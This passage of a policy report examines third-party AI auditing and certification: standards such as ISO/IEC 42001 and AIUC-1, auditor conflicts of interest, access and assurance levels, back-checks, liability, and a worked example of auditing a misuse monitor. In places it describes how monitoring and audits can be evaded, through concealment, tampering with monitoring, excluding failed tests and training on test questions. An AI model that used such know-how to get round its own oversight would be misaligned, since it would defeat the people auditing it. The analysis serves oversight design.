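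ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certifiers. ISO (2025) describes it as an AI-specific supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The general standard already bars certifiers from selling advice on the systems they certify. The supplement covers staff competence, conflicts of interest and the withdrawal of certificates, and includes a compulsory annex on audit time. Rules on time are useful because a certifier could otherwise undercut its rivals by spending fewer days on each audit.

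The supplement came out in July 2025. According to the audit firm Sensiba, the American accreditation body ANAB had granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 ten months earlier. The first accredited certifiers therefore started work before the AI-specific rules were final. When the British standards body BSI launched its edition, it warned that many of the British firms offering AI assurance also developed AI (National Technology News, *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers*).

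AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, programs that can take actions such as issuing refunds. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a vendor's listing, AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones. An auditor reviews the company's controls once a year, and AIUC tests the agent at least once a quarter. If the agent changes the day after a test, up to three months could pass before the next test.

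The AICPA, an accountants' body, owns the criteria for SOC 2 examinations and is revising them. The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

The AICPA and AIUC describe their joint offering of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). "Comprehensive" overstates the review's scope, because a company still chooses which of its agents to submit.

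| | What it attests | Evidence | Duration | Owner | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has a working system for governing AI | Mainly policies, records and interviews | Three years, with annual checks | ISO and IEC | That any particular model is safe |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | A certifier is fit to certify companies against 42001 | The certifier's staff, procedures and audits | Set by the accreditation body | ISO and IEC | That the certifier can test a model |
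| AIUC-1 | A particular agent meets AIUC's requirements | Technical tests and a review of controls | One year, with quarterly tests | AIUC | That the company's other agents are safe, or that this one is safe in a new use |
| SOC 2 | Controls meet the AICPA criteria the company selected | An accountant's tests of those controls | Covers a stated date or past period | AICPA | That the AI gives accurate or harmless answers |

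Companies have an incentive to stretch these meanings. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to accounting firms, announced that its AIUC-1 certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. The tests support only the narrower claim that the agents met certain requirements when AIUC tested them. Some auditors encourage the broader reading. BSI, which earns fees from auditing for the certificate, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it helps companies show their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for real use.

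AIUC-1 also has conflicts of interest. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor picks its own auditor and, because the standard doesn't define "AI agent", decides what counts as one. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies.

AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance makes them careful, since they would lose money by insuring bad agents. Suppose that overlooking a fault raises the yearly chance of a $5 million claim by one percentage point. If AIUC carried the whole risk, its expected losses would rise by $50,000 a year, perhaps more than it earns from the certificate. But it would lose nothing if the certified company bought no insurance or the policy didn't cover the victims' losses, so the incentive protects some people much better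 than others.

### Who should appoint and pay the assessor?

Evidence from other audit markets suggests that the most valuable change would be to stop AI companies from choosing their own assessors. A public or independent body could assign an assessor from an approved list and pay a fixed fee out of a levy on developers. The assessor could then write a harsh report without losing the client.

This would cost developers money and sometimes give them an assessor who doesn't know their systems well. Developers could also get round it by objecting to candidates on grounds of confidentiality until a friendly one came up, or by hiring the assessor's staff afterwards. The body would have to limit objections to proven conflicts of interest, publish the reasons for each objection, and make assessors wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed.

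Insurers could pay for audits instead, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes them as natural customers because they want accurate estimates of risk. But they have no financial stake in damage beyond the policy limit. An insurer that has sold $50 million of cover loses the same amount whether an accident causes $50 million of damage or $5 billion.

If developers keep paying their auditors, capping the share of an auditor's fees that can come from any one client would make it less dependent on that client. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other professions typically treat 10% or 15% of annual fees as the danger level. Under a 15% cap, an auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven. The White House Accord has six signatories, so an auditor that worked only for them would exceed the cap. It could comply by taking on smaller AI companies or by selling other services, which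 might create new conflicts.

A ban on advising and auditing the same client would stop assessors from checking their own work. But in a field with few experts, it would also limit developers' choice of auditor, because a developer that hires the best team as consultants could no longer use it for audits. Firms could evade the ban by moving the consulting to a sister company, or by giving free advice during the audit and charging for it in the fee. The ban would have to cover affiliated firms and a period before and after each audit, while still letting auditors explain the faults they find.

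Individual auditors can have conflicts too, because many experts own shares in the companies they would assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company and suggests that recent employees of developers could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. It acknowledges that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does the real work.

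### How much access is enough?

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far an auditor had to rely on the company's word:

| Level | Basis for the conclusions | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of tests, documents and company statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of direct evidence, including a check that the tested model is the one in use | Hidden training runs, or faults in areas the auditor did not sample | $1 million or more |
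| AAL-3 | Years of monitoring, with full information about the company's activities | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are very rough estimates. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the leading edge. In January 2026, it said AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

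These levels would make it harder to present a three-week test as a thorough investigation. At AAL-1, an auditor might report no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Readers would know that the auditor took the company's statements largely on trust and might have missed abilities that only skilled testers can bring out.

A minimum right of access lets an auditor insist on seeing what it needs when a developer is reluctant. For a serious audit, that access should include versions of the model without safeguards, internal risk assessments, incident reports and private interviews with staff. The main drawback is the risk of leaks. Auditors can reduce this risk by working at the developer's offices on monitored computers, and software can let them run tests without seeing all the underlying data. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried one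 such tool, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Developers could technically obey an access rule while answering slowly or supplying only flattering records. Auditors could counter this by randomly choosing which logs to examine. If a company refused access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* would have auditors assume the worst, as financial auditors can when a client withholds evidence. The paper also says companies should not train their models on an auditor's test questions, and suggests that auditors hide distinctive text in the questions so they can tell whether a company has done so.

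### What should the public learn?

A right to publish adverse findings stops a developer from paying for an audit and hiding the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. The company would publish a summary, and the auditor would confirm that it was fair. The company could correct errors and add a response, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about what to remove.

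Publishing audits can also make them less candid, because a developer may tell an auditor less if its admissions could end up in a lawsuit. The developer could also label embarrassing material confidential, or cancel the audit when the first results look bad. A public register could expose cancelled audits if it listed each audit's scope and expected report date before work began. New York's law on hiring software had no such register, so nobody could count the audits that employers commissioned and then withheld.

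A public statement of scope would cost almost nothing and correct many misunderstandings about certificates. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered, because a vague phrase such as "the agent" may not include the product they are buying. The statement should also cover what the auditor excluded and why.

A precise but very narrow scope statement would still comply, and few customers may read it. The owner of the standard could require a short sentence such as "Covers the customer-service agent only, tested in October 2026" wherever the certificate's logo appears. A company that advertised the certificate without this sentence would lose the right to use the logo.

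### Who checks the assessor?

Suppose an auditor reports 100 test results but invents five of them. If a second team repeats 20 of the tests, chosen at random, it has a 68% chance of including at least one with an invented result. Some invented results will happen to be right, so repeating the test won't always expose them. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching the auditor falls to 41%.

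Because there are so few leading developers, the second team should repeat part of every audit instead of repeating a few audits in full. If the overseer gave each of six audits an independent 20% chance of being fully repeated, there would be a 26% chance (0.8⁶) that none were repeated that year.

AI models complicate back-checks because they can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the auditor reports that a safeguard fails 1% of the time, and the second team finds four failures in 200 attempts, or 2%. If the auditor were right, at least four failures would still occur by chance about 14% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a problem. At least twelve failures would occur by chance about once in a million. The overseer therefore needs to set a tolerance in advance and judge auditors on many results.

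Back-checks add cost and let more people see confidential material. A developer could also make them useless by changing the model between the first audit and the back-check. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep a copy of the exact version and settings that the first auditor tested.

Accreditation keeps out incompetent assessors and gives the others a status they could lose. Outside accreditation, as in the ISO system, would be more credible than AIUC's practice of accrediting its own auditors, but small non-profits might struggle to pay the fees, and established firms could lobby for entry rules that suit them. Assessors could also learn to produce tidy files without doing better work, so accreditors should repeat some of the assessors' tests as well as read the paperwork.

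### What happens when an assessment is wrong?

Letting victims sue negligent auditors would give auditors a financial reason to be careful. But a specialist firm that earns $1 million from an audit could not pay for a disaster costing billions, so it might refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where audits are most useful. Auditors could also try to avoid liability by disclaiming responsibility in their contracts or working through a company with few assets.

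One compromise is to cap the auditor's liability at several times its fee and require the auditor to carry insurance, while leaving the developer's liability uncapped. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warns against a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable.

Withdrawing a certificate protects customers when a system changes or an assessor discovers a mistake. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that certificates state the model version and safety settings they cover, and lapse automatically after a material change. This would make frequent updates expensive, and a company could call a major change minor to avoid a new audit. Software could help by querying a model regularly and detecting when its pattern of answers changes. Someone would still have to decide how big a change must be to end the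 certificate, and the paper notes that experts have not agreed on this.

Customers also need to know when a certificate is withdrawn, so a public register should list suspended and withdrawn certificates as well as current ones. Otherwise a company could leave the old logo on its website and rely on nobody checking.

### Which wider systems have people proposed?

Several proposals combine these measures into a larger system.

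In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues looked at audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable for their algorithms, and that much depends on who can conduct the audits and what happens afterwards. Their proposals include a national incident-reporting system to help auditors decide what to investigate, and a board to oversee auditors. They particularly want to help outsiders, such as researchers and journalists, who investigate companies without a contract.

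Outside critics don't depend on the companies they examine for fees, and they found many of the faults in consent banners. But an advanced model can have problems that are visible only from inside the company, and giving every critic access to its secrets would be reckless. If an accreditor decides which critics get access, it may exclude the troublesome ones the proposal is meant to protect.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. Competition would reward regulators that found cheaper and better ways to achieve those outcomes, and a government could revoke the licence of any that fell short. Clark co-founded Anthropic, an AI company that such a system would regulate.

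Private regulators could compete by being lenient, as New York's car-testing garages appear to have done. The proposal relies on the government noticing, which is difficult if the worst accidents are rare. Suppose each client of a strict regulator has a 1% yearly chance of a major accident, and each client of a lenient regulator has a 2% chance. If each regulator has five clients, the strict one has a 78% chance of five years without a major accident, and the lenient one has a 60% chance. A government that waited for accidents would probably learn too late which regulator was lenient, so it would have to judge them on near misses and back-checks instead.

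**Independent verification organisations.** Several American states have considered bills in which the state approves private bodies to verify AI systems. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. Supporters hope this defence would persuade companies to volunteer for stricter checks than lawmakers could write. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares auditors of advanced models, who would verify safety procedures and legal compliance, to accounting firms.

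Giving certified developers legal protection is dangerous if the certificate is weak. Suppose a developer faces a 2% yearly chance of a $500 million claim, an expected cost of $10 million a year. A safety measure costing $3 million a year would halve the risk and save $5 million, so the developer should pay for it. But if a $500,000 certificate blocked the claim, the developer would buy the certificate and skip the safety measure, because the victims would bear the $10 million expected loss.

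*Frontier AI Auditing* makes the same objection, warning that broad liability protection in return for shallow audits would leave nearly everyone worse off. It argues that protection is most justified when users knowingly misuse a model in ways that good practice could not have prevented. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A more limited reward for certification would let a developer argue that it took reasonable care, while still allowing victims to prove that it did not.

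**AVERI's auditing system.** The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a non-profit think tank trying to make outside audits of advanced AI effective and universal. Besides the assurance levels, AVERI wants an accreditation programme, audit requirements in government purchasing, and a government-backed non-profit "auditor of auditors". It also wants auditors to examine the whole company, including AI systems that only its staff use, because testing one public model can miss risks elsewhere in the company.

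The proposal's biggest weakness is that it leaves most of the content of safety standards to others, although the paper acknowledges that audits need meaningful standards. American rules mostly require developers to have safety policies without specifying how strict those policies must be. An auditor who checks a company against its own policy may therefore reward it for promising little.

Its contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which could gain work from more auditing. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. These interests don't make the recommendations wrong, and many companies would find it inconvenient if someone other than the developer had to pay for AAL-3 audits.

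In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed something like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers have the expertise to write good tests. But if they also control the body's budget and rules, it could have the same problem as IAB Europe, whose members needed a common signal more than valid consent.

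Desai, the head of Schellman, wants rules on assessors' qualifications and conflicts of interest. Desai thinks that neither technical testers, who understand models, nor traditional auditors, who understand evidence and company controls, are automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system. Schellman already audits for AIUC-1, so it could gain from rules based on existing accreditation, though Desai says the requirements must remain practical for smaller developers. The rules would still let clients choose among the qualified firms.

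### One audit under two arrangements

Suppose a developer needs an outside audit of the controls that stop criminals from using its model for hacking. The model is supposed to refuse dangerous requests, and a monitoring program to catch any that get through. The developer's policy allows the monitor to miss at most 5% of attacks.

First, suppose the developer chooses the auditor. The developer asks three firms for proposals and picks one that offers a short test of the public model. The contract leaves out a more powerful model that only the developer's staff use. The auditor simulates 1,000 attacks, and the monitor misses 80, or 8%. The developer then argues that 34 of the missed attacks were harmless and should not count. Without them, the monitor has missed 46 of 966 attacks, or 4.8%, and it passes.

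The developer might be right about the 34 attacks, but the auditor has to decide while hoping for next year's contract, and nobody else will see the excluded cases. The published summary, that the monitor met the company's standard, is true but leaves out the excluded attacks and the more powerful model.

Suppose a law requires the audit, and an independent body assigns the auditor from a pool funded by a levy. The body defines the scope in advance, including the internal model and a rule for which attacks count. A second team repeats a fifth of the tests and reviews every exclusion. The body publishes a summary whatever the result.

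| | Auditor chosen by the developer | Auditor from the pool, with back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Future work | An unfavourable report may lose the client | The developer has no say in the next assignment |
| Effort | Skipping tests saves money, and the client may not mind | The second team may expose skipped tests |
| Scope | The developer can negotiate exclusions | The independent body decides |
| Expertise | The developer can pick a team that knows its systems | The pool may have no suitable team available |
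| Confidentiality | One outside team sees the secrets | Two teams see them |
| Criteria | The developer's own 5% limit applies | Someone else can set the limit, but may have little evidence for it |

Under the pool, an auditor no longer risks losing a client's future fees by being honest, so the main temptation left is to save effort. If the auditor could save $100,000 by skipping some tests and had a 41% chance of being caught, a penalty above about $244,000 ($100,000 ÷ 0.41) would make skipping them unprofitable. The body could collect much of that penalty by withholding part of a $1 million fee, without proving a case in court.

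If six developers each had a $1 million audit, and a back-check repeating a fifth of the work added $200,000 to each, the pool would need $7.2 million a year before administration, or $1.2 million per developer. Finding enough people would probably be harder than raising the money. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of advanced AI. It put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. If each audit needed six people and each back-check three, auditing all six developers at once would take 54 people. Many of the best candidates would have recently worked for a developer or would be hoping to work for one.

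Random assignment is less effective with such a small pool of auditors. If only three teams can do the work and one has a conflict of interest, the developer has a 50% chance of guessing its auditor. Training academics and security testers would enlarge the pool, but slowly. Until then, the body might have to assign a lead auditor from a large firm and add a few specialists, even though this makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake.

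Confidentiality would also limit the second team. The developer might reasonably refuse to let details of a successful attack leave its premises, so both teams may have to work there. The developer could then see who was running the tests and perhaps guess what they were looking for. Auditors who work for rival developers could also carry secrets between them, even without meaning to.

Back-checks cannot show whether a 5% failure rate is acceptable. Two honest teams could agree that the monitor misses 4.8% of simulated attacks, while real criminals use methods neither team tried. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The independent body would have to revise its tests often and publish its reasons for each limit, so that outsiders could challenge a standard that was too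 weak.

Stan reports that the six signatories of the White House Accord plan to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. That leaves too little time to set up a levy or a pool, but the signatories could still publish each auditor's terms and scope, fix the pass criteria before testing starts, and pay a second firm to repeat some of the tests. They would still choose both firms, but a favourable report would depend on two auditors with separate reputations.
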